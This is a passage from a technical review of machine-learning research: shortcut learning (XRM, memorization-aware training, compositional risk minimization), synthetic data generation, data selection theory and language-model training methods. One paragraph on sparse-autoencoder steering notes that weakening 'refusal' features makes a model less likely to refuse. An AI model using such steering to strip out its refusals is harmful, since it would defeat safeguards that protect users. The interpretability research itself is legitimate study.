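XRM, short for cross-risk minimization, is designed to meet that requirement. Earlier methods such as Just Train Twice find the exceptions by looking for training errors. A network that trains for too long memorizes the exceptions and stops getting them wrong, so the developer has to stop training at the right moment and needs group labels to identify that moment. On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues found that this approach reached a worst-group accuracy of 79% with perfectly timed stopping and 68% without it.

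XRM instead looks for errors on examples that a network has not seen. It splits the training data at random into two halves and trains one network on each, so every example is new to one of the two. During training, each network also predicts the labels of the other's examples. XRM then replaces an example's training label with that prediction, with probability

(p − 1/K) · K/(K − 1)

where p is the confidence of the prediction and K is the number of classes. For two classes this is 2p − 1, which is zero for a guess and 0.9 for a prediction made with 95% confidence.

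Suppose most cows in the training data stand on grass, but one stands on sand. The network that has not seen this picture classifies it as a camel with 95% confidence, so the label will probably change to "camel". The other network, which trains on the picture, then no longer has an exception to memorize and relies even more on the background. This makes its predictions more biased for the examples the first network trains on. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber", and its purpose is to produce two networks that misclassify nearly all the exceptions.

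After training, XRM compares both networks' predictions with the original labels and marks every example that at least one network gets wrong. An example's group depends on its class and whether it was marked, in both the training and validation data. To choose settings, a developer picks the pair of networks that ended with the most changed labels. The procedure takes about as much computation as one ordinary training run. Any method that needs group labels can then use these groups. The following worst-group accuracies are for group DRO, averaged over ten runs and measured against human group labels.

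| Dataset | Class labels only | Human group labels | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet backgrounds | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

XRM averages 78.1% across all seven datasets, compared with 70.1% for the human labels, but its lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST. The human labels for that dataset record only which of two training sets an image came from, and colour usually matches the class label in both. XRM finds the digits with the unusual colour. On the other six datasets, the human labels average about half a point higher, which is still a strong result for XRM because it uses no group labels.

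XRM's lead over other automatic methods is smaller than the paper's discussion implies. Pezeshki and colleagues name Just Train Twice as the runner-up among methods without group labels, with an average of 58.9% on the first four datasets against 80.4% for XRM. Their results table also includes BAM, which averages 79.8% and beats XRM on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The groups XRM finds also work better with some training methods than others. Subsampling them gave only 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 71.1% for human-labeled groups.

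XRM assumes that the feature a network learns fastest is the misleading one. To show what happens when this is false, the team built pairs of coloured-digit datasets whose pooled training data are indistinguishable. In one pair, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. XRM with group DRO scores 71% against 37% for ordinary training if colour fails at test time, but 57% against 85% if shape fails. The training data don't show which case applies, so a developer has to decide from outside knowledge whether to use XRM.

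### Why memorization makes a shortcut permanent

Exceptions to a shortcut should counteract gradient starvation. If the shortcut works on 90% of the examples, the large loss on the other 10% should keep the network learning. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), Reza Bayat of Mila, Pezeshki and colleagues argued that memorization removes this pressure to learn. Bayat and Pezeshki contributed equally to the paper.

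They used a linear classifier with labels y of +1 or −1 and inputs of the form

x = (x_y, γx_a, ε)

The core feature x_y is centred on the correct label. The spurious feature x_a is centred on an attribute a, which equals the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. The factor γ = 5 makes the spurious feature larger and so faster to learn. The remaining entries, ε, are random noise specific to each example, like a fence post that appears in one photograph. If the classifier's weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent raises the logit of a typical example about 20 times as much through the spurious feature as through the core one.

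Without the noise, the classifier relies on the spurious feature at first and gets the typical 90% of examples right. The exceptions still have a high loss, which only the core feature can lower, so the classifier gradually shifts to that feature and ends up correct on both typical and exceptional test examples. With the noise, it can assign weight to the accidental details of each exception instead. The training loss then reaches zero while the classifier still relies on the spurious feature, so it fails on new exceptions.

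The team proved a version of this for linear classifiers, very large datasets and very weak weight decay. The classifier fits every training example with or without noise. Without noise, its predictions for new examples converge to y. With noise, they converge to a, which gives 50% test accuracy. The proof requires enough noise entries that the noise in different examples barely overlaps, and a spurious feature strong enough that the classifier learns it first.

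Evidence from deep networks is more mixed. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) switched off up to three channels of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, choosing those with the largest weights or gradients. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points on the rare groups but by at most about two on the common ones, while test accuracy on the rare groups stayed fairly stable. This suggests that a few channels store details of the rare training examples. But the network's training accuracy on the two rare groups was only 48% and 70%. The network still failed on these groups, even though it was far from the complete memorization that the theorem describes.

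Memorization-aware training, the proposed remedy, adds a correction to the logits during training:

loss = cross-entropy of softmax(f(x) + log p̄(· | x))

Here f(x) is the list of logits, softmax turns logits into probabilities, and p̄ is the probability of each class predicted by whichever of two paired XRM networks did not train on the example. Before applying the correction, the method calibrates p̄ using how often each held-out prediction occurs with each true label.

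Suppose 90 of 100 pictures show an animal on its usual background, and p̄ gives the correct animal a probability of 0.9 for those and 0.1 for the other ten. When a new network's logits are all zero, the strength of the training signal from each picture is one minus that probability. The 90 typical pictures push the network towards using the background with a total strength of 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the ten exceptions push against it with 10 × 0.9 = 9. These cancel because the correction already accounts for everything the background can predict. All 100 pictures push the network towards using the animal's shape, with a total strength of 18. In ordinary training, each picture starts with a signal of 0.5, so the net push towards the background is 45 − 5 = 40.

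Without group labels, memorization-aware training had a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds, 89.9% on CelebA, 73.0% on MultiNLI and 68.1% on CivilComments. The average was 79.8%, slightly below the 80.4% for XRM with group DRO, and the shortfall comes from CivilComments. When Bayat and colleagues used group labels to choose settings, the average rose to 81.8%. The new method's advantage over XRM is therefore mainly convenience, since it never has to divide the training data into groups. It still needs the XRM networks and relies on the same assumption about which feature is misleading.

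The team also estimated how much each Waterbirds example affects the network's prediction for that same example, a measure of memorization. Under ordinary training, this effect was larger for the rare groups. Memorization-aware training reduced it and made it more even across groups.

They argue that shifting the logits is more robust than reweighting because it changes the boundary that training eventually reaches. They demonstrate this with a shift that grows with the size of the weights, but the correction in memorization-aware training is fixed for each example, so it is unclear whether the advantage carries over. The published algorithm also still uses early stopping. Fazla and Hashemi later used a similar logarithmic correction to score the difficulty of each example's core feature and select a small training set.

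Memorization is not always harmful. In a small regression experiment with errors in the training labels, Bayat and colleagues found that a little example-specific noise in the inputs let the model memorize those errors separately and still learn the true curve. With ten times as much noise, the model learned the curve only partly, and with no noise, it distorted the curve to fit the errors.

### Combinations missing from the training data

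All of these methods need at least a few exceptions in the training data. If there are no cows on sand, there is nothing to reweight, discover or memorize. Mahajan and colleagues studied this case, which they call compositional shift. Every animal and every background appears somewhere in training, but some combinations appear only at test time.

Compositional risk minimization (CRM) assumes that each attribute makes a separate contribution to the appearance of an image. If z = (z₁, …, z_m) lists the attributes of an image x, its probability is

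p(x | z) = exp(−Σ E_i(x, z_i)) / Z(z)

The energy E_i(x, z_i) is low when the image fits attribute value z_i, and Z(z) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The energies can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the image, but the animal's energy cannot depend on the background label, nor the background's energy on the animal label.

This makes it possible to calculate the energy of an unseen combination from those of seen ones:

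E(cow, sand) = E(cow, grass) + E(camel, sand) − E(camel, grass)

The coefficients 1, 1 and −1 add up to one. Mahajan and colleagues define the discrete affine hull of the training combinations as the set of all combinations that can be written as a weighted sum of them with coefficients adding up to one. They prove that CRM extends correctly to every combination inside the hull and that no method can guarantee this outside it under the same assumptions. If the training data contain only cows on grass and camels on sand, the hull contains no other combinations. The data must also include cows on sand or camels on grass before the method can infer the other.

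The hull grows quickly as the data become more varied. If m attributes each take d values and d is large, the hull of 2c(md + d log d) randomly drawn combinations covers all dᵐ possible combinations with probability above 1 − 1/c. For five attributes with ten values each, the formula gives about 1,460 draws for 90% certainty, out of 100,000 possible combinations.

Training a full model of images would require Z(z), which is usually too expensive to compute, so CRM trains a classifier instead. It predicts all the attributes together, and the logit for a combination is minus the sum of its energies, plus the logarithm of how common the combination is in training, minus a learned bias. A second step adapts the classifier to the test data. It treats all combinations as equally common and calculates a new bias for each one, including those it has never seen:

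B\*(z) = log average[exp(−Σ E_i(x, z_i)) / r(x)]

The term r(x) is the model's estimate of how likely image x is in the training data, up to a factor that cancels. Dividing by r(x) turns the average over training images into a sum over all possible images, which is the definition of Z(z). The bias for cows on sand can therefore be calculated from images of other combinations.

To test CRM, the team removed one group at a time from the training and validation data of five benchmarks and averaged the results. A sixth benchmark, NICO++, already lacked some of its 360 groups in training. Logit correction, one of the methods compared with CRM, offsets the logits to compensate for a spurious correlation. The worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

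| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Logit correction | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0 | 42.3 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| CelebA | 39.0 | 67.8 | 57.4 | 81.8 |
| MetaShift | 60.5 | 63.8 | 68.2 | 73.4 |
| MultiNLI | 7.5 | 34.3 | 54.3 | 58.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.9 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 67.9 |
| NICO++ | 35.3 | 36.7 | 35.3 | 40.3 |

CRM led on all six datasets, although its lead on NICO++ was smaller than the uncertainty in its score. The second step is essential, because when the team kept the originally learned bias, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds and from 58.7% to 30.4% on MultiNLI. When the team added three more spurious attributes to CelebA, CRM's lead over the next best method grew from 14 to 28.9 points.

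CRM's averages include some weak results, such as 31.0% when one particular MultiNLI group was missing. The guarantee assumes that the energies are additive, that the classifier fits the training distribution perfectly and that the developer knows how common each combination will be at test time. Unlike XRM, CRM needs a label for every attribute of every training example. It has no general advantage when all the groups are present in training. On the unmodified MetaShift benchmark, it scored 74.7%, against 80.7% for group DRO.

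## Recent research on training data and language models

Balancing, XRM and compositional risk minimization are all ways to learn more from a fixed training set. Pezeshki has also worked on which data a network should train on and, since 2025, on large language models. Other researchers led most of these projects. The most recent is *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* by Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), whose conference version of 25 March 2026 still lists Pezeshki at FAIR.

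### Generating the examples a classifier finds hard

A text-to-image model can generate unlimited labelled pictures for training a classifier, because the prompt, such as "school bus", also serves as the label. But adding more pictures helps less and less, because many of them are redundant or too easy. One remedy is to generate a huge pool and keep only the pictures that the classifier is unsure about, but this wastes most of the computation. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) instead steered the generator towards such pictures from the start. Pezeshki and Reyhane Askari-Hemmat, who had also worked on negative momentum, contributed equally to the paper.

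Askari-Hemmat had led a forerunner of Deliberate Practice, *Feedback-guided Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Classification* (2023). In that project, the team trained a classifier on real images with very unequal class sizes, used its feedback to guide the generator, and trained a new classifier on the real and generated images together. Deliberate Practice uses no real training images and updates the feedback as the classifier learns.

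The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in many small steps. A network ε estimates how to change the picture at each step. Deliberate Practice makes a rough guess at the finished picture, gives it to the classifier and calculates the entropy of the classifier's answer:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of class y. With two classes, H is 0.69 when the classifier is split evenly and 0.06 when it is 99% confident. The method then finds the small change to the unfinished picture x_t that would raise H fastest, and adds it to the step:

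ε̃ = ε(x_t, y) + ω∇H

The first term pulls the picture towards a school bus, and the second pulls it towards one that the classifier might not recognize. With ω = 0, the generator produces ordinary pictures.

Training starts on an ordinary set of generated images. Whenever accuracy on a validation set of real photographs stops improving, the generator makes a new batch using the classifier's current entropy, and training continues on the enlarged set. The repeated updates matter because an image's difficulty changes during training. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues tracked images that the classifier got wrong when they were added, and found that it had made fewer errors on the same images earlier in training. The guided images of school buses also changed, with odd colours or grey buses early on and unusual shapes and viewpoints later. This fits Pezeshki's earlier research on the order in which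 networks learn features, although it is only one example.

The team tested the method on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on a subset with 100 classes. The table compares it with training on real photographs and on the best earlier synthetic training set. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last two columns give accuracy on sketches and artistic renditions rather than photographs.

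| Classes | Training images | Number of images | Training steps | Photographs | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Real | 130,000 | 100,000 | 88.5 | 37.1 | 60.8 |
| 100 | Earlier synthetic set | 6.5 million | 635,000 | 73.3 | 42.0 | 59.4 |
| 100 | Deliberate Practice | 1.9 million | 100,000 | 74.3 | 52.0 | 76.6 |
| 1,000 | Real | 1.3 million | 200,000 | 82.6 | 32.5 | 44.6 |
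| 1,000 | Earlier synthetic set | 64 million | 315,000 | 54.0 | 32.4 | 52.5 |
| 1,000 | Deliberate Practice | 9.1 million | 200,000 | 55.1 | 36.0 | 57.2 |

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues report using 3.4 times fewer images and 6 times fewer training steps with 100 classes, and 8 times fewer images and 30% fewer steps with 1,000 classes. The figure of 8 does not quite match their results, where the saving is 7 times with 9.1 million images and nearly 10 times with 6.5 million, which gave 54.1%.

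Those comparisons use other groups' published results, so some of the difference may come from the training set-up. The team's own comparison, which used the same classifier and number of steps, is better evidence. In it, 400,000 images from Deliberate Practice matched 3 million unguided ones on the smaller benchmark, and 640,000 beat 13 million on the larger one.

Models trained on real photographs are still far better at recognizing photographs, by 14 points with 100 classes and 27 with 1,000. Models trained on the synthetic images do better on sketches and renditions, but some of that advantage comes from the generator, since the earlier synthetic sets also beat real photographs in two of the four comparisons. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs, Deliberate Practice scored 66.3% with 100 classes, lower than the earlier synthetic set's 72.3%.

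A guided picture takes 1.82 times as long to generate as an ordinary one. Even so, the team found that guidance used about a fifth of the compute needed to generate a pool of pictures and discard most of them. Both approaches lowered accuracy when the team pushed them too far, probably because some of the pictures with the highest entropy are bad.

### When a smaller dataset is better

Hard examples can harm training if their labels are wrong. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) worked out when training on a selected subset should beat training on the full dataset, allowing for errors in both the labels and the selection.

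In their model, each example x is a list of d random numbers, and its true label is the sign of xᵀw\*, which indicates the side of a flat boundary x is on. The training labels come from a "generator" with a slightly different boundary, w_g. An imperfect selector, which they call an oracle, uses a third boundary, w_o, and treats examples close to it as hard. A "keep hard" rule keeps examples with |xᵀw_o| below some threshold, and a "keep easy" rule keeps those above it. A stricter version also discards every example whose label disagrees with the oracle's. A linear classifier then trains on the remaining examples.

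If ρ is the cosine of the angle between w_g and w\*, the share of wrong training labels is

error = (1/π) arccos ρ

An angle of 18°, for example, makes 10% of the labels wrong. The same formula gives the oracle's error rate from its own angle to w\*. Dohmatob and colleagues used random matrix theory to derive the exact test error of the trained classifier when d and the number of examples n become very large in a fixed ratio.

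They then compared ways of keeping the same fraction of the data. They proved that, with abundant data and a nearly perfect oracle, keeping the hardest examples is best if the labels are also nearly perfect, while keeping the easiest is best if the labels are poor. This is probably because hard examples are the most informative about where the true boundary lies but have the least reliable labels. For example, if the generator's boundary is off by 18°, an example 0.1 standard deviations from the true boundary has the wrong label 38% of the time, compared with about one time in a thousand at one standard deviation.

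The team simulated four cases, with little or much data and with good or poor labels, and compared "keep hard" with random selection. Discarding most of the data helped only when data were abundant and the labels were good. In the other three cases, using all the data gave the lowest error. The settings listed for this simulation are contradictory. When the generator is perfect, w_g and w\* point the same way, so the oracle must make the same angle with both, but the paper gives a cosine of 0.5 for one and 1 for the other. This is probably a misprint, because the simulated errors match the theory. In a separate check of 15 settings, predicted and measured errors differed by 1.8% on average.

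The team also tested the theory on ImageNet, using one network both to label the images and to select among them. Keeping easy examples worked better when that network had trained on 160,000 images, but with 1.2 million, keeping hard examples worked better and did nearly as well as training on the true labels. The theory predicts this switch, but the experiment doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because an oracle that is also the generator can't be much more accurate than the labels it selects from.

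A further experiment looked at model collapse, in which a model gets worse as it trains repeatedly on its own output. Over several rounds, accuracy fell when the network trained on all of its own labels but held steady when it trained only on hard examples that passed a validity check. Dohmatob and colleagues had linked collapse to poor generators, for which easy examples work better according to their theorem. The validity check may explain why hard examples worked here, because it removes the wrong labels that make them risky.

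Dohmatob and colleagues also applied the theory to conflicting results on teaching language models mathematics. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, other groups had found that 1,000 carefully chosen examples raised a model's score from 16.5% to 56.7%, while the full pool of 59,000 raised it to 53.3%. On the hardest AIME questions, however, the score rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They argue that both results follow from the theory because the model is a strong generator for most of the questions and a weak one for the hardest.

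That explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and nobody measured ρ for these models. The training sets also came from different sources, so they differed in more than size. On the hard questions, training on 10,000 examples even gave a higher score (52.1%) than training on 114,000 (47.9%).

### Steering a language model through sparse features

The choice of training data influences what a model learns. Activation steering changes a trained model's behaviour while it runs, by altering the numbers passed between its layers. A simple version adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers that represents some behaviour. A model represents more features than it has numbers in a layer, so the features overlap. Because of this overlap, called superposition, a vector meant to change one feature also changes others.

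Reza Bayat, who also led the memorization paper, worked on this problem with Pezeshki and three others. Bayat, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces*, first translate the activations into a longer list in which most entries are zero. They do this with a sparse autoencoder, a pair of simple functions:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)  and  x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

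Here x holds the model's activations, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and z is the longer, sparse list. Training adjusts the weights W and b so that x̂ reproduces x while few entries of z are active. Ideally, each entry stands for a single recognizable feature.

The team finds the entries tied to a behaviour by comparing pairs of prompts that differ in it. One prompt might contain a refusal and the other a helpful answer to the same question. Entries that respond to the topic should be active in both, while those tied to refusing should differ. Strengthening or weakening the refusal entries makes the model more or less likely to refuse. Pezeshki's 2013 paper on image denoising found its noise units by a similar comparison.

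The team tested the method on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. In February 2025, the abstract of *Steering Large Language Model Activations in Sparse Spaces* described "finer-grained control". According to the more cautious abstract of the later version, for the COLM conference, the method steers about as well as the ordinary dense method, and its advantage is interpretability, including the ease of combining features. In larger autoencoders, the steering vectors became sparser and came closer to using one entry per meaning.

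Other groups have reported mixed results. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared many ways of controlling Gemma 2 and found that plain prompting beat every steering method, while sparse autoencoders were not competitive. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) partly rebuts this finding. With well-chosen and correctly labelled features, sparse autoencoders performed about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. This suggests that the choice of features, which Bayat makes using prompt pairs, matters a great deal.

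Both abstracts of the steering paper describe guiding language models towards desired behaviour as a key challenge in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. This is the joint wording of five co-authors, not a personal statement by Pezeshki.

### Long inputs and distant goals

Two other preprints from 2025 concern how models handle large inputs. In one, *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that look up earlier text. They found that some heads always look at nearby text, while others switch between nearby and distant text. They also found that nearby text alone is enough to predict which heads will need distant text.

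Sarthak Mittal led the other preprint, *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2025), with Mahajan, Lajoie and Pezeshki. Amortized learning means training one model on many tasks so that it can handle a new one quickly, as a language model does when it picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Such models can take in only a limited number of examples at once. The team's method reads the examples in small batches and improves its solution after each batch, much as gradient descent does. According to the abstract on Mila's website, the paper also classifies existing methods by whether they adapt to a new task in separate parameters outside the model, inside the model, or both.

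The future summaries paper, *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, returns to gradient starvation. A language model normally learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the correct text so far. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a puzzle in which several paths lead out from one starting point. The model receives a list of all the connections and has to write out the path to a given goal. Only the first step requires planning, because during training the model is given the correct path so far and can look up each later step in the list. Once it has learned this shortcut, only the first step provides a useful training signal, and the model never learns to plan.

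Existing multi-token methods add outputs that predict a few tokens further ahead. Mahajan and colleagues instead add a single output that predicts a summary of the text to come. In the simplest version, the summary is the set of upcoming tokens, regardless of order. This version solved the puzzle perfectly for paths of length six and eight, while ordinary training and multi-token prediction failed. But such a summary includes irrelevant tokens, and in a second puzzle its benefit disappeared once the text had more than six unrelated parts.

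The main method therefore learns the summary. A second language model reads the text backwards, from the end towards the current position, and learns to predict the token just before the part it has read. Its internal state keeps whatever in the later text helps with that prediction. The forward model then trains on

loss = next-token loss + ‖A(past) − R(future)‖²

where R(future) is the backward model's state and A(past) is the forward model's attempt to predict it. The team trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and obtained the following scores, in per cent. For mathematics and programming, a problem counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

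| Test | Next token | Multi-token | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

Learned summaries beat next-token training on five of the six tests, although the lead on MATH was within the margin of error. But at 3 billion parameters, the multi-token method used in the DeepSeek-V3 model did better than learned summaries on four of the six.

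The method also roughly doubles the computation needed for training, because the backward model is as large as the forward one and trains for as long. Mahajan and colleagues gave every method the same data but did not count the backward model's computation. They argue that this is reasonable because new text is running out faster than computing power. In a run that repeated 50 billion tokens 20 times, learned summaries again beat next-token training. A developer with plenty of text and a fixed amount of computing power would still need to know whether a larger or longer ordinary training run would make better use of the extra computation.
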